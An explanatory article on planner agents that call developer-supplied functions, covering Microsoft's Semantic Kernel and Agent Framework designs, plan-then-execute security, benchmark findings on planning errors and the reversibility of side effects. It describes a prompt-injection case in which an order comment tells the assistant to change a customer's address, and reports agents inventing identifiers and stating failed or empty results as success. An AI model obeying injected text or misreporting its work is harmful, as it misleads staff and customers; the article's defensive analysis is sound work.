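# Planner agents that call developer-supplied functions: how they fail and how permissions limit the damage

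## How a planner turns a developer's functions into a plan

A planner agent is a language model that carries out plain-language requests by using functions supplied by a developer. Each function is a piece of software that looks something up or changes something. Most papers call these functions tools. The model decides which ones to run, with what inputs and in what order, and the part of the agent that makes these choices is called the planner. The software around it, called the framework, shows the model the functions, runs the ones the model picks and returns the results. Companies use such agents for customer service, research, data analysis and programming. Because the functions act on real systems, a bad choice can move money or destroy records, and much of the engineering around planner agents goes into limiting the damage.

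Take an invented online shop whose staff have an assistant with five functions:

- `find_order` looks up orders by customer and item.
- `issue_refund` returns money for an order.
- `send_email` sends a message from the shop's address.
- `update_address` changes where a customer's parcels go.
- `delete_customer` erases a customer's record.

A staff member types "refund Ana for the broken lamp and tell her". The request doesn't include an order number, price or email address, so the planner must look those up first. Two of the five functions are irrelevant to the task, but they are visible to the planner, and it could call them.

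### The calling loop

Before any request comes in, the developer registers the functions with the framework and writes a function description for each: a name, a short explanation and a list of parameters. The planner reads these descriptions in place of the code. Microsoft's *Planning*, a documentation page for the company's open-source framework Semantic Kernel, breaks what follows into seven steps:

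1. The framework writes each description out as a schema in JSON, a text format that programs can parse.
2. It sends the model the conversation so far, together with the schemas.
3. It parses the reply to see whether the model has written a message for the user or asked for a function.
4. If the model has asked for a function, the framework reads off the name and the arguments.
5. It runs the function with those arguments.
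6. It returns the result to the model.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until the model has finished the task or needs help from the user.

One request by the planner to run a function with particular arguments is a call. For Ana, the first call might look like this:

```json
{"function": "find_order", "arguments": {"customer": "Ana", "item": "lamp"}}
```

The framework runs `find_order` and gets back order 4417, a table lamp at 39 euros, along with Ana's email address. It appends that record to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model's second reply calls `issue_refund` for order 4417 and 39 euros. The payment service confirms the refund, the framework appends the confirmation, and the model's third reply calls `send_email`. The fourth reply tells the member of staff in plain text that Ana has been refunded. The whole task takes four requests to the model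 and three function calls.

No list of the three steps existed at any point in this run. Microsoft's *Planning with Semantic Kernel using Automatic Function Calling* (2024) tells developers to look for the plan in the chat history, where each function, its arguments and its result appear in order. The plan here is a record of choices that the model made one by one.

A model can also output several function calls in a single reply. In an example from Microsoft, a user wants all the lights toggled. The model first calls a function that lists the lights, which shows that one is on and one is off. It then makes both calls to switch them in one reply. This saves time and carries little risk with lights. But if the shop's planner called the refund and email functions together, Ana might read that her money was on its way even though the payment service had just refused the refund.

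A model on its own can only generate text, as Microsoft (2026) noted when it released a ready-made version of the loop, so the framework has to run the functions. Microsoft's *What is a Plugin?* describes how the framework routes each request to the matching function in the developer's code. When a reply arrives with a call to `delete_customer`, Ana's record is still intact, and code that runs before the function can still block the call. In Semantic Kernel, a filter can do this. Microsoft's *How to Get Started using Semantic Kernel .NET* (2024) shows one that runs before each function and can change the call or abort it. Microsoft also suggests that developers use the loop to restrict the available functions, require approval for some actions and log every step. Developers have to add these controls themselves. In Semantic Kernel's automatic mode, with no filter in place, the framework runs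 the functions the model requests.

### What the planner reads and what it can do

Microsoft tells developers to describe each function's inputs, outputs and side effects, because otherwise the model will not call the function correctly. A side effect is any change a call makes besides returning a value. For example, `issue_refund` returns a confirmation number, and its side effect is that 39 euros leave the shop's account. Nothing ensures that a description matches its code. If a developer mistakenly described `delete_customer` as taking a customer off the mailing list, the planner would have no way to detect the error before the record was deleted.

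The shop's five functions are all native functions, meaning ordinary program code. Frameworks also let developers register a stored prompt as a function. Microsoft gives an example of each kind: a short C# method that returns the current time, and a file with a template for a story on some topic in some number of sentences. When something invokes the story function, the framework fills in the blanks and sends the resulting text to a model. To a planner both kinds look alike, a name with some parameters, but they go wrong differently. Given the wrong order number, `issue_refund` will faithfully refund the wrong order. A prompt function that drafts an apology to Ana may produce a clumsy one today and a good one tomorrow, and neither does anything until somebody sends it. (The line is a little blurry, since a template can itself contain a call to a native function. The framework then runs that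 function while filling in the template, and the model has no say in the matter.)

Permissions and credentials determine what a native function can reach. A permission is a right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the orders table or issuing refunds from the shop's payment account. A credential is the password, key or token that software uses to prove its identity to another system and get the permissions that identity holds. For functions that need login details, Microsoft suggests a wrapper through which the hosting application supplies them, so that the model never handles them. This keeps the payment key out of the conversation, where it might leak, but doesn't limit what the key allows. If the planner calls the function with a refund amount of 3,900 euros instead of 39, the function signs in with the same key and the payment service receives a valid request.

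A planner's authority is everything it can actually do through its functions and their credentials. The usual standard for how much authority it should have is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. Suppose each order record has a comment field that anyone with the parcel's tracking link can write in. Somebody adds a comment to Ana's order telling the assistant to also change her address to one they supply. `find_order` returns the whole record, and the framework appends it to the same text as the staff member's request. The model may well ignore the comment, but it may also call `update_address`.

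### Three forms of plan

The loop as described so far goes by the name of ReAct, for "reason" and "act": the model thinks about what to do, makes a call, reads the result and thinks again. A planner can instead write down the whole plan before anything runs:

```
1. order = find_order(customer="Ana", item="lamp")
2. issue_refund(order_id=order.id, amount=order.price)
3. send_email(to=order.email, body="We have refunded your lamp.")
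```

The plan needs placeholders such as `order.price`, since nobody has looked the order up yet. Staff can read all three lines before any money moves. But the plan has no branch for what to do if Ana has bought two lamps, or if a colleague already refunded her this morning, so in either case the run will stop with an error at step 2 or, worse, refund the wrong lamp. A planner that chose one call at a time would get two orders back and could ask which lamp broke.

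The remaining option is for the model to write its plan as program code:

```python
orders = find_order(customer="Ana", item="lamp")
if len(orders) == 1 and not orders[0].refunded:
    result = issue_refund(order_id=orders[0].id, amount=orders[0].price)
    if result.ok:
        send_email(to=orders[0].email, body="We have refunded your lamp.")
else:
    print("A person needs to look at these:", orders)
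```

This version can handle two lamps and an earlier refund because the model included code for both cases. But a program, even with branches, is still a plan made in advance. It can't handle an unexpected detail that somebody would have to notice by reading, such as a comment saying that a replacement lamp is already in the post.

### What Microsoft tried

Microsoft's frameworks have used all of these forms since 2023, and the company explained most of its changes of mind in public.

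Planners first worked from written plans. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Planners* (July 2023) presented the Sequential planner. A developer gave it a goal, and it used a stored prompt to have the model write a plan in XML, a markup format made of nested tags. The framework then parsed the XML and ran the steps as functions, passing one step's output to the next where needed.

By December, Microsoft was telling developers to stop using the XML planner. Microsoft had invented the XML dialect, so the prompt had to teach it to the model from a single worked example, and according to Microsoft's *Migrating from the Sequential and Stepwise planners* (2023), the result was often not valid XML. The model also started to hallucinate once a developer had registered more than a few functions. Microsoft still liked the idea of planning all the calls in advance, and listed three advantages: a developer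 could inspect the entire plan before running it, could save it and run it again later without calling the model, and used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) than with one call at a time.

The Semantic Kernel team fixed this by changing the language in which the model writes its plan. Researchers at Microsoft had found that models plan better in a language they were trained on. The team tried C#, Python and JavaScript, and Microsoft's *The future of Planners in Semantic Kernel* (2024) reports, without giving figures, that all three did "remarkably better" than XML. But the team decided that it could not safely run model-written code in a company's systems without very tightly locked containers, so it looked for a language too limited to do harm. It chose Handlebars, a templating language that has loops and conditions but can otherwise do little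 more than call helper functions the developer has provided.

Using Handlebars instead of Python gave the planner less authority but made it worse at its job. Models had been trained on far less Handlebars than Python, so the team had to keep adding instructions to the prompt, until the new planner used about as many tokens as the XML planner it had replaced. In July 2024, Microsoft announced that it would drop the Handlebars planner and promised a successor that would write Python, now that its cloud service offered suitable containers.

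Meanwhile, planners that choose one call at a time were becoming unnecessary. The original Stepwise planner used a long prompt to walk the model through ReAct. Then OpenAI built function calling into its models, so that the model itself produces structured calls like the one for `find_order` above, and other companies followed. Early versions had trouble making several calls in sequence, so Microsoft kept a planner that first made the model list the steps it would need. As the models improved, Microsoft complained that this extra step made streaming hard to implement, parallel calls less likely to work, existing conversations difficult to reuse and the planner awkward to customise. It told developers to use plain function calling instead.

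On the same day, Microsoft published a small comparison of the stepwise planner and plain function calling. Each used GPT-4 with two functions available and was asked for the current time and the weather in Boston. Microsoft reports that both gave the same answer, but the planner used about 1,380 tokens and function calling about 240. The test covered only one easy request with no side effects, and Microsoft had already decided to retire the planner. Still, the gap is large enough that function calling probably does use fewer tokens on simple tasks. Both methods choose one call at a time, so the result is not evidence about plans written in advance. Microsoft has since removed the Stepwise and Handlebars planners from Semantic Kernel and now recommends function calling for new agents.

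The program-writing idea returned in April 2026 in Agent Framework, Microsoft's merger of Semantic Kernel with its other agent framework, AutoGen. Version 1.0 came out on April 2 (Microsoft, 2026), and InfoQ (2026) reports that both predecessors went into maintenance mode. The new feature, CodeAct, gives the model a single function, `execute_code`, and lets it write a short Python program that calls the developer's functions.

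Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a model adds up the orders of each of eight users, with discounts and taxes. The task took dozens of calls. Both conditions used the same model, prompt and five functions.

| | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 27.81 s | 6,890 |
| One program | 13.23 s | 2,489 |

Microsoft's result gives some support to the old claim that writing the whole plan at once saves time and tokens. But Microsoft reports only one run, on a task that suits the method about as well as any could, with many small lookups, no surprises and nothing to undo. It gives time and token counts but no error rates.

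CodeAct also partly addresses the safety worry of 2023. The program runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment that starts fresh for each run and has no access to files or the network unless the developer grants it. When the program calls one of the developer's functions, that function runs outside the sandbox, in the shop's own process, with all its usual access, as Microsoft states explicitly. The sandbox therefore protects the shop's server from the model's Python but doesn't protect Ana's money, because `issue_refund` moves the same amount whether it is called from the sandbox or directly.

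Microsoft therefore advises against CodeAct where calls have side effects that a user should see one at a time, such as sending email or spending money. Its later documentation page, *CodeAct*, adds that the approach saves little overhead when a task needs only one or two calls. Ana's refund is a poor candidate because it spends money and needs barely more than two calls. A summary of last month's lamp refunds would suit CodeAct much better.

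### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

Microsoft's reasons for and against written plans were mostly about cost, accuracy and convenience, but the main reason the approach still has defenders is security. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) make the security case for a design they call plan-then-execute, in which a planner writes the complete plan and a separate executor carries it out step by step. The executor may be a plain loop in code, a small model that matches steps to functions, or a full ReAct agent that handles one step at a time. Some designs add a verifier, human or automated, that checks the plan before anything runs.

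Plan-then-execute improves security because the planner finishes before the first result comes back. A ReAct planner reads each result before it chooses the next call, so text injected into any result can steer it. In the shop, the comment on Ana's order contains a request to change the address, but the three-step plan does not include `update_address`, and the comment arrives too late to add it. Del Rosario and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security meaning that outsiders cannot alter which operations run or in what order.

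Attackers can still alter what goes into those operations. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page cannot make the agent call anything new, but can make it send the chief executive a phishing message from a trusted sender. How much an attacker can alter depends on the executor. If the shop's executor is code that copies `order.price` into the refund, a comment claiming that the price was 900 euros has no effect. If the executor is a model that reads the whole record to work out the amount, the comment might change the refund, and the plan would still look normal.

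A fixed plan cannot react to what happens while it runs. When a step fails, as with Ana's second lamp, the usual remedy is re-planning, where the planner reads what happened and writes a new plan. Del Rosario and colleagues count this as an advantage over ReAct agents, which can get stuck repeating a failed call. They are probably right, but re-planning gives up some of the security of a fixed plan. A planner that reads the results also reads the injected comment, and the new plan can contain a call to `update_address`. The developer can reduce this risk by returning only an error code ("two matching orders") and withholding the record, but then the planner has less information about what went wrong. CodeAct has the same weakness at a different point. Injected text cannot rewrite a program that is already running, but the program's output goes back to the model, which can then write another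 program.

Del Rosario and colleagues also claim that planning everything first improves the model's reasoning. By 2024, however, Microsoft had concluded that extra planning logic on top of the model could sometimes reduce accuracy. Neither side backs its claim with a direct measurement. Del Rosario and colleagues rely on the general finding that models do better when they reason step by step. Newer models do much of that without a separate planning stage, which may fully explain the disagreement. The security argument is stronger because it depends on what the planner has and has not read rather than on how good the model is.

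Plan-then-execute is different from the "plan mode" that many agents now have. The version of the loop that Microsoft released in July 2026, which it calls a harness, has a plan mode, an execute mode and a to-do list. According to Microsoft (2026), the agent writes a plan and a list of tasks in plan mode, then switches to execute mode, and it can add and remove tasks as it goes. The list helps the model keep track of a long job, but the agent still runs the ordinary loop, so a comment that gets the model to change Ana's address can also get it to add that change to the list first.

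### What Microsoft recommends in late 2026

For open-ended or conversational tasks, Microsoft still recommends function calling in a loop, one call or one batch of calls at a time. For a process whose steps the developer already knows, its Agent Framework documentation recommends a workflow, which is a graph of steps fixed in code, though some steps may use a model. If an ordinary function can do the job, the documentation advises writing one instead of using an agent. An older version of the same page explained that an agent adds "unnecessary uncertainty, latency, and cost" to a well-defined sequence of operations.

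The underlying question, as Microsoft puts it, is whether the model or the developer should decide what happens next. Letting the model decide works well when the right path depends on the conversation, but becomes a liability when the process has rules, such as requiring a compliance check before a new customer gets an account. *Agent Framework Builders Skills Now Available for Enhanced Development* (van Valkenburg, 2026) gives the most recent guidance, from November, and recommends the smallest pattern that fits. A single agent is enough if the job needs only functions and a conversation, a harness suits a job that needs a longer operating loop, and a workflow suits one that needs explicit stages and checkpoints.

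Program plans remain a marginal option. In September, developers still had to install the CodeAct package as a pre-release, according to *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026). *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* (Jeff, 2026) announced the public preview of a managed harness in November. With this new option, Microsoft operates the loop and the sandbox, and the developer supplies the functions. The code between a model's request and the function is then largely Microsoft's, so a shop that wants its own check before every refund would do well to put it inside `issue_refund`.

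These recommendations are compatible in the case of Ana's refund. The steps always follow the same sequence: find the order, check that nobody has refunded it, pay the refund, and send the email only if the payment went through. A developer can write them as one native function, `refund_and_notify`, which takes an order number and reads the price from the shop's own records. The planner still has to interpret a loosely worded request to identify which order the staff member means. It can still refund the wrong order, but it can no longer send the email before the payment or make up the amount.

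## Wrong functions, wrong arguments and wrong order

A planner can get Ana's refund wrong by choosing badly, even when no attacker is involved and all five functions work as described. A planning error is a choice that fails to carry out the request. The choice may be whether to make a call at all, which function to call, what arguments to pass, what order to make the calls in, or when to stop. A bug inside `issue_refund` or an outage at the payment service is not a planning error, although the planner can respond badly to either.

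The table shows the common errors in the shop, and what happens when the framework compares each call with the function's schema.

| Error | In the shop | Schema check |
|---|---|---|
| No call where the task needs one | The planner writes "Ana has her refund" without calling `issue_refund` | Nothing to check |
| A function that does not exist | It calls `refund_order` | Rejects the call |
| The wrong existing function | Asked to take Ana off the mailing list, it calls `delete_customer` | Accepts it |
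| An invented or mistaken argument | It refunds order 4471, which belongs to another Ana | Accepts it |
| A call before its inputs exist | It calls `issue_refund` before `find_order` has returned an order number | Accepts any number in the right format |
| A lost intermediate result | `find_order` returned a price of 39 euros, and six calls later the planner refunds 93 | Accepts it |
| Stopping too soon | It pays the refund, never sends the email and reports that it has finished | Nothing to check |

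One run can contain several of these errors, and they are easy to confuse afterwards. A refund with the wrong order number may mean that the planner never looked the order up, that it looked it up and lost the number, or that nobody told it which Ana. Each cause has a different fix. The developer can make the lookup come first, repeat the number where the planner will see it, or have the planner ask. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with business software, makes a similar distinction. It counts an ID, name or date as invented only if neither the user nor the record of the run supplied it, and treats forgetting something already established as a separate error.

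### What software can reject

Before running a call, the framework can check that the function exists and that the required arguments are present and have the right types. A call to a nonexistent `refund_order` function fails this check, and so does a refund of "thirty-nine" euros where the schema requires a number. Neither refund goes through, and the planner gets an error message and can try again.

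Early lists of planner errors focused heavily on mistakes like these. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes one from 2024, ToolScan, which has seven types of error. A schema check would catch four of them: nonexistent functions, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and badly formatted output.

Newer models seldom call nonexistent functions or pass the wrong number of arguments. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, logged every faulty call that seven models made in a controlled test. These two mistakes made up 2.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and under 1% of each other model's, including almost none of GPT-5's 6,054. The rest were well-formed calls with wrong values. The test somewhat exaggerates the share of well-formed calls because every value in it is a three-digit number, so a wrong value always has the right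 type. In the shop example, a made-up order number would often match no order, and `issue_refund` would return an error.

Valid calls that are wrong also do more damage than invalid ones. Suppose two customers named Ana bought lamps this month, and the planner picks the wrong one because it takes the first record it finds. The order exists, the amount matches the price, and the shop's credential permits refunds, so the payment service confirms the refund. The planner then emails the wrong customer, and the staff member reads that the job is done. Nobody has a reason to check the refund until the customer who should have received it complains.

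Functions that only read data can mislead in the same way. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a factory assistant running on Qwen3-32B about defects at the bonding station. The model made up a plausible station ID, and the database returned an empty result because it had no rows for that ID. The assistant took this to mean there had been no defects and reported that quality at the station was excellent. A "no such station" error would have prevented this.

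Some experimental evidence suggests that a plain refusal is safer than a plausible but faulty result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke functions while four agents worked through 30 multi-step tasks on real files and databases. Between 6% and 26% of the 2,100 runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, and the type of fault affected this rate more than the model did. When a function returned partial data, the rate reached as high as 38%. When it refused outright, the agents tended to admit failure. A monitor that checked the agents' claims against the functions' output cut the average rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. The study didn't measure planning errors directly, because the faults were in the functions, but a planner that has just fetched the wrong record is in much the same position as one whose function returned half a record.

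A rejected call can still leave a problem. If the planner has already emailed Ana to promise a refund, rejecting the refund call leaves the shop with a promise it hasn't kept, though the harm comes from the email, which was a valid call. A developer can also turn some accepted errors into rejected ones. If `issue_refund` required both a customer number and an order number, and refused when the two didn't match, a refund sent to another Ana's order would usually fail.

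### Calls that never happen

Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, studied 1,980 invoice tasks. Agents had to query and update a database in every task, and in half of them also had to read the invoice from an image. The models tested were five sizes of Qwen2.5 and two versions of Functionary, which are both open models, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 series and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, completed 13.9% of the tasks. The 7-billion version completed 57.3%, the 14-billion version 96.6%, and the 32-billion version all of them, as did GPT-4.1.

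The small models mostly failed when they should have started a database call. The researchers examined 200 of these failures from three small models. In about 68%, the model made no call at all. For instance, when asked to query the database, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes just wrote a fluent sentence giving an invoice's payment amount. In the other 32%, the model attempted a call but garbled it, for example by writing `database_query` instead of `db_query_tool`. A framework can catch a garbled call, but it cannot detect that a fluent sentence should have been a query.

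Size doesn't fully explain the results, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse (95.1%) than the 32-billion one. The open models also ran in compressed form on modest hardware. The perfect scores don't show that only small models miss calls, because the invoice agents had only three functions between them. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Alibaba Cloud, the share of requests that produced no call rose from 8% to 19% as engineers gave the model more functions.

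### Calls in the wrong order, with the wrong values

The controlled test by Maekawa and colleagues isolates ordering errors. A program generates functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep` and connects them in a hidden graph, so that one function's output is another's input. The planner is given the list of functions, some starting values and the value it has to find. It must use the input and output types to infer which function feeds which. A function that receives wrong inputs returns a random wrong number, with no error message. Some tasks also include up to 40 functions that the solution doesn't need.

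| Calls needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | 46.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

Longer tasks should fail more often, because each extra call is another chance to go wrong. If GPT-5 had the same independent chance of getting each call right, its 72.5% success rate on five-call tasks would imply about 94% per call and about 28% on twenty-call tasks. Its actual rate on twenty-call tasks was 15%, so longer tasks apparently make each call harder too. Success also depends on how the calls are connected. On ten-call tasks, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the final function drew directly on all the others, but less than 30% when the functions formed a chain between four and eight links long.

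Depending on the model, 67% to 81% of errors were calls that needed a value the planner had not yet obtained. In nearly all the other errors, the planner used a wrong value for something it had already established. In one run, GPT-5 obtained the number it needed on its fifth call, then called two irrelevant functions. On its ninth call, it used the output of one of those functions instead of that number.

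GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3% when each function returned, along with its own result, a list of every value found so far. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse. The list gave the model no new information, since every value was already in the conversation, and it even included values that the model had got wrong. GPT-5's gain therefore strongly suggests that it had been losing track of its own results. The shop's framework could repeat earlier values in the same way by adding a line such as "order 4417, 39 euros, not yet refunded" to every result.

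*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) also found that most failed calls had missing inputs, though not for every model. It tested ten models on travel-planning tasks in which each function has a price and the planner has to find the cheapest route to the answer. The test environment tracks what the planner has obtained and treats a call as invalid if any of its inputs are missing. Across all ten models and 381 five-step tasks, 1,093 calls failed for that reason, against 49 with a wrong name or malformed parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made about 90% of the 1,093, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 53, GPT-5 made one and Gemini 2.5 Pro made none.

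GPT-5 almost never called a function too early in the travel test but did so constantly in the other, probably because of the functions themselves. The travel functions have names like `Location_Refinement_Step2` that show the order, the prompt explains the sequence, and a premature call fails visibly. In the other test, the names are meaningless and a premature call returns a believable number. Developers control all of these things, so those who use clear names and strict functions should see results closer to the travel test.

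Some planners also kept calling functions after they had finished the task. Qwen3-14B completed a shopping task on its third call and then made three more. Even GPT-5 repeated 11 calls that had already succeeded. An extra search wastes a few cents, but a planner that repeats `issue_refund` may pay Ana twice.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each of its 4,209 cases, a model either writes a complete plan or continues a run already under way, and a second model grades the answer. When the models continued a run, the most common fault for all twelve was broken logic, which includes missing prerequisites and steps in an impossible order. It affected 12.7% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, and 44.3% for the worst. Fabricated facts appeared in less than 3%.

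Plans also failed by leaving out part of the task. GPT-4o's plans did this 33.5% of the time and GPT-5's only 2.9%, so the problem seems to be shrinking as models improve. But 16.4% of GPT-5's plans still broke a stated rule or constraint. In the shop, the planner might issue the correct refund to the correct Ana for her lamp, but after the refund period had ended. These grades were for plans that hadn't been carried out, so three models also carried out plans on two other benchmarks. Revising each plan once in response to criticism improved the results modestly, by 3.4 to 5.5 points on one benchmark, which suggests that the grades measure something real.

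The newest model in these four tests is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Maekawa and colleagues and Qian and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, and Huang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4.1. Current models would probably score higher on the same tasks, so the percentages are most useful for showing which errors occur under which conditions.

### Filling in what nobody said

If a staff member types "refund Ana" and the shop has two customers with that name, the planner should ask which one, but it often guesses. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2024 study, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to make up a plausible value when a request lacked a required one. The study attributed this to training, which rewards a model for predicting a likely next word, such as a plausible order number. *The Semantic Training Gap* similarly reports that the factory assistant's model invented 43% of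 the identifiers it supplied over 72 calls when parameters accepted any text.

Sun and colleagues tested this by making solvable tasks unsolvable, so that the right response was to decline. They contradicted the instructions, removed information the task needed or removed a function it needed, with 100 cases of each. These are the shares in which a model declined:

| Model | Contradictory instructions | Missing information | Missing function |
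|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% |

Models detect contradictions much more reliably than missing information, presumably because a contradiction appears in the text. Gemini 3 Pro wrote better plans than Gemini 2.5 Pro but declined less often in all three columns, so newer models don't always do better at this. For a shop, missing information is the main worry, because staff constantly leave things out of requests.

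Some invented arguments are the developer's fault. A schema can require that a customer ID be text, but it can't easily convey that the shop writes its IDs as "USR-12345" and dates with the year first. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends adding a few sample calls to the function description. In the company's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%. Samples show the format of an ID but not which ID is Ana's, so a planner that has no order number may still invent one, now in a more convincing format.

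### Long lists and lookalikes

Every function a developer adds is one more that the planner can pick by mistake. In 2023, Microsoft reported that its early planners did poorly with more than about half a dozen functions, and that their replacements could handle two to three times as many before they started to hallucinate. The limit has since risen. Anthropic's current documentation page, *Tool search*, reports that accuracy starts to fall at 30 to 50 functions. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested small models and found that their accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the number of functions rose from 10 to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, picked the right function 98.4% of the time with 10 functions and 88.2% of the time with 100.

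There is also a hard limit on the number of functions, since each description takes up part of the text that a model can read at once. Li and colleagues could fit 98 of Alibaba Cloud's functions into DeepSeek-V3.2, 125 into Claude Opus 4.5 and 774 into Gemini 3 Flash. A single Alibaba security product has more than 921. Slow responses become a problem well before a model reaches its limit. With 120 functions, Qwen3-Max took over 100 seconds to choose one and write its arguments.

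However, functions with similar meanings probably cause more wrong choices than the length of the list does. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which accuracy fell for either reason. The effect of similar functions can be large. Sun and colleagues added between two and ten functions that resembled the right ones but were irrelevant to the task. The share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, and GPT-5 used the added functions more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 7.3. In the test by Maekawa and colleagues, irrelevant functions did the most harm to most models when their types matched those of the needed functions, while GPT-5 did slightly better with unrelated functions added than with none.

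So the shop could add a weather function and a currency converter without much risk. If it added `refund_shipping`, `refund_goodwill` and `cancel_and_refund`, it should expect the planner to confuse them, even though the list would still have only eight entries. Anthropic gives a similar pair, `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Calling the second by mistake sends a private message to a whole group.

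Choosing one step at a time limits the harm from lookalikes. When models continued an existing run, the same decoys lowered GPT-5's score by only 6.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by less than one. A complete plan contains many choices, and one wrong function early on can ruin everything after it. A developer has to weigh this risk against the protection that a fixed plan gives from injected text.

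### Searching for functions on demand

The obvious remedy for a long list of functions is to show the planner only the relevant ones. Microsoft built this into its early planners using vector similarity search. The software converts each function description and the user's request into lists of numbers that roughly capture their topics, then picks the descriptions closest to the request.

Microsoft dropped the feature in December 2023 and explained why with an example. A user going to the hardware store wants to paint the ceiling and floor of a 20-by-30-foot room the same colour, and asks how much paint to order if each can covers 30 square feet. The answer is 40 cans, and finding it takes multiplication and division. The request mentions neither operation, and its words about paint, ceilings and floors are likely to make the search return home-improvement functions, or the mathematical functions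 named Ceiling and Floor, which round numbers up and down. The search finds functions related to the subject of a request, which may not be the ones needed to carry it out. Microsoft advised developers to write their own filters, for instance by first having the model identify the user's intent and then loading the functions for that kind of task.

Newer systems let the planner search for functions itself. In Anthropic's version, which is now on by default, the planner starts with a summary of the available functions and searches whenever it needs one. Each search loads up to five functions. The search still only matches words in names and descriptions, but the planner writes the query after thinking about the task, so it can search for "multiply" even though the user only mentioned paint.

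In Anthropic's internal tests with large function libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a test from early 2026, with 250 tasks and functions from 36 servers, in which search cut token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. The tests differ and both companies have a product to sell, so the comparison is loose, but the gain in accuracy seems to shrink as models get better at reading long lists. For the newest models, the main reason to use search may be to reduce cost.

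Search also adds errors when it fails to find the right function. Li and colleagues built a search service for more than 3,000 functions that combines similarity of meaning with matching words, and the right function was among its first 15 results 98% of the time. At that rate, five separate lookups would all succeed about 90% of the time, if the misses are independent. The service reduces this problem by returning a function together with the others that must run before it. On some requests with specialist vocabulary, accuracy was only 80.8% until the service began rewriting them with knowledge of the field, which raised it to 99.7%.

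If a search doesn't return the right function, the planner may call a similar one instead. Search also shortens the list of functions the planner reads without limiting which ones it can call. Anthropic's catalogue holds up to 10,000 functions, and the planner can load any of them by searching for it. A shop that hides `delete_customer` behind search makes an accidental call less likely, but the planner can still load the function with one query.

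## Side effects of calls, and whether they can be undone

A planner can call the right function with the right arguments and still cause an unwanted side effect. Suppose the shop's stock system treats every refunded item as returned to stock. When the planner refunds Ana's broken lamp, as the staff member asked, the stock count rises by one even though Ana threw the lamp away.

Wrong calls and unwanted side effects can occur separately. If the planner looks up the wrong Ana's order, nothing in the shop changes, because `find_order` only reads data. Better planning would prevent that error but would not correct the stock count, because the planner reads nothing about the stock system.

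Agents increasingly use functions that modify outside systems. They access many of these functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling functions on outside servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 published MCP functions. Functions that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

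### Grading calls

A developer can ask whether a function only reads data, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether anyone can reverse its effect. A function is safe to repeat, or idempotent, if a second identical call changes nothing further. *POLAR* (2026) takes its definition of reversibility from classical planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state.

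| Function | Only reads? | Safe to repeat? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | Yes | Yes | Nothing to reverse |
| `update_address` | No | Yes, it sets the same address again | Yes, if somebody kept the old address and no parcel has left |
| `issue_refund` | No | No, Ana gets 78 euros | Only by charging Ana again |
| `send_email` | No | No | No |
| `delete_customer` | No | Yes, the second call finds nothing to delete | Only from a backup |

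A function such as `delete_customer` can be safe to repeat but still dangerous to run once. The grades also depend on how the developer built the function. The shop's `issue_refund` pays out an amount, so two calls pay twice. If it instead ensured that order 4417 had been refunded, a second call would do nothing.

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop adds a `read_message` function for customers' emails, and opening a message marks it as seen. The planner opens a complaint while looking for something else. An employee who works through the unread messages therefore never sees it, and the customer waits for an answer. The developer probably thought of the function as read-only. Marking the message as unread would undo the change in the mailbox, but it would not recall a read receipt already sent to the customer.

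A read that changes nothing in the shop still adds text to the conversation. If an order record contains a password, the model's provider receives the password, and the planner may copy it into a later call.

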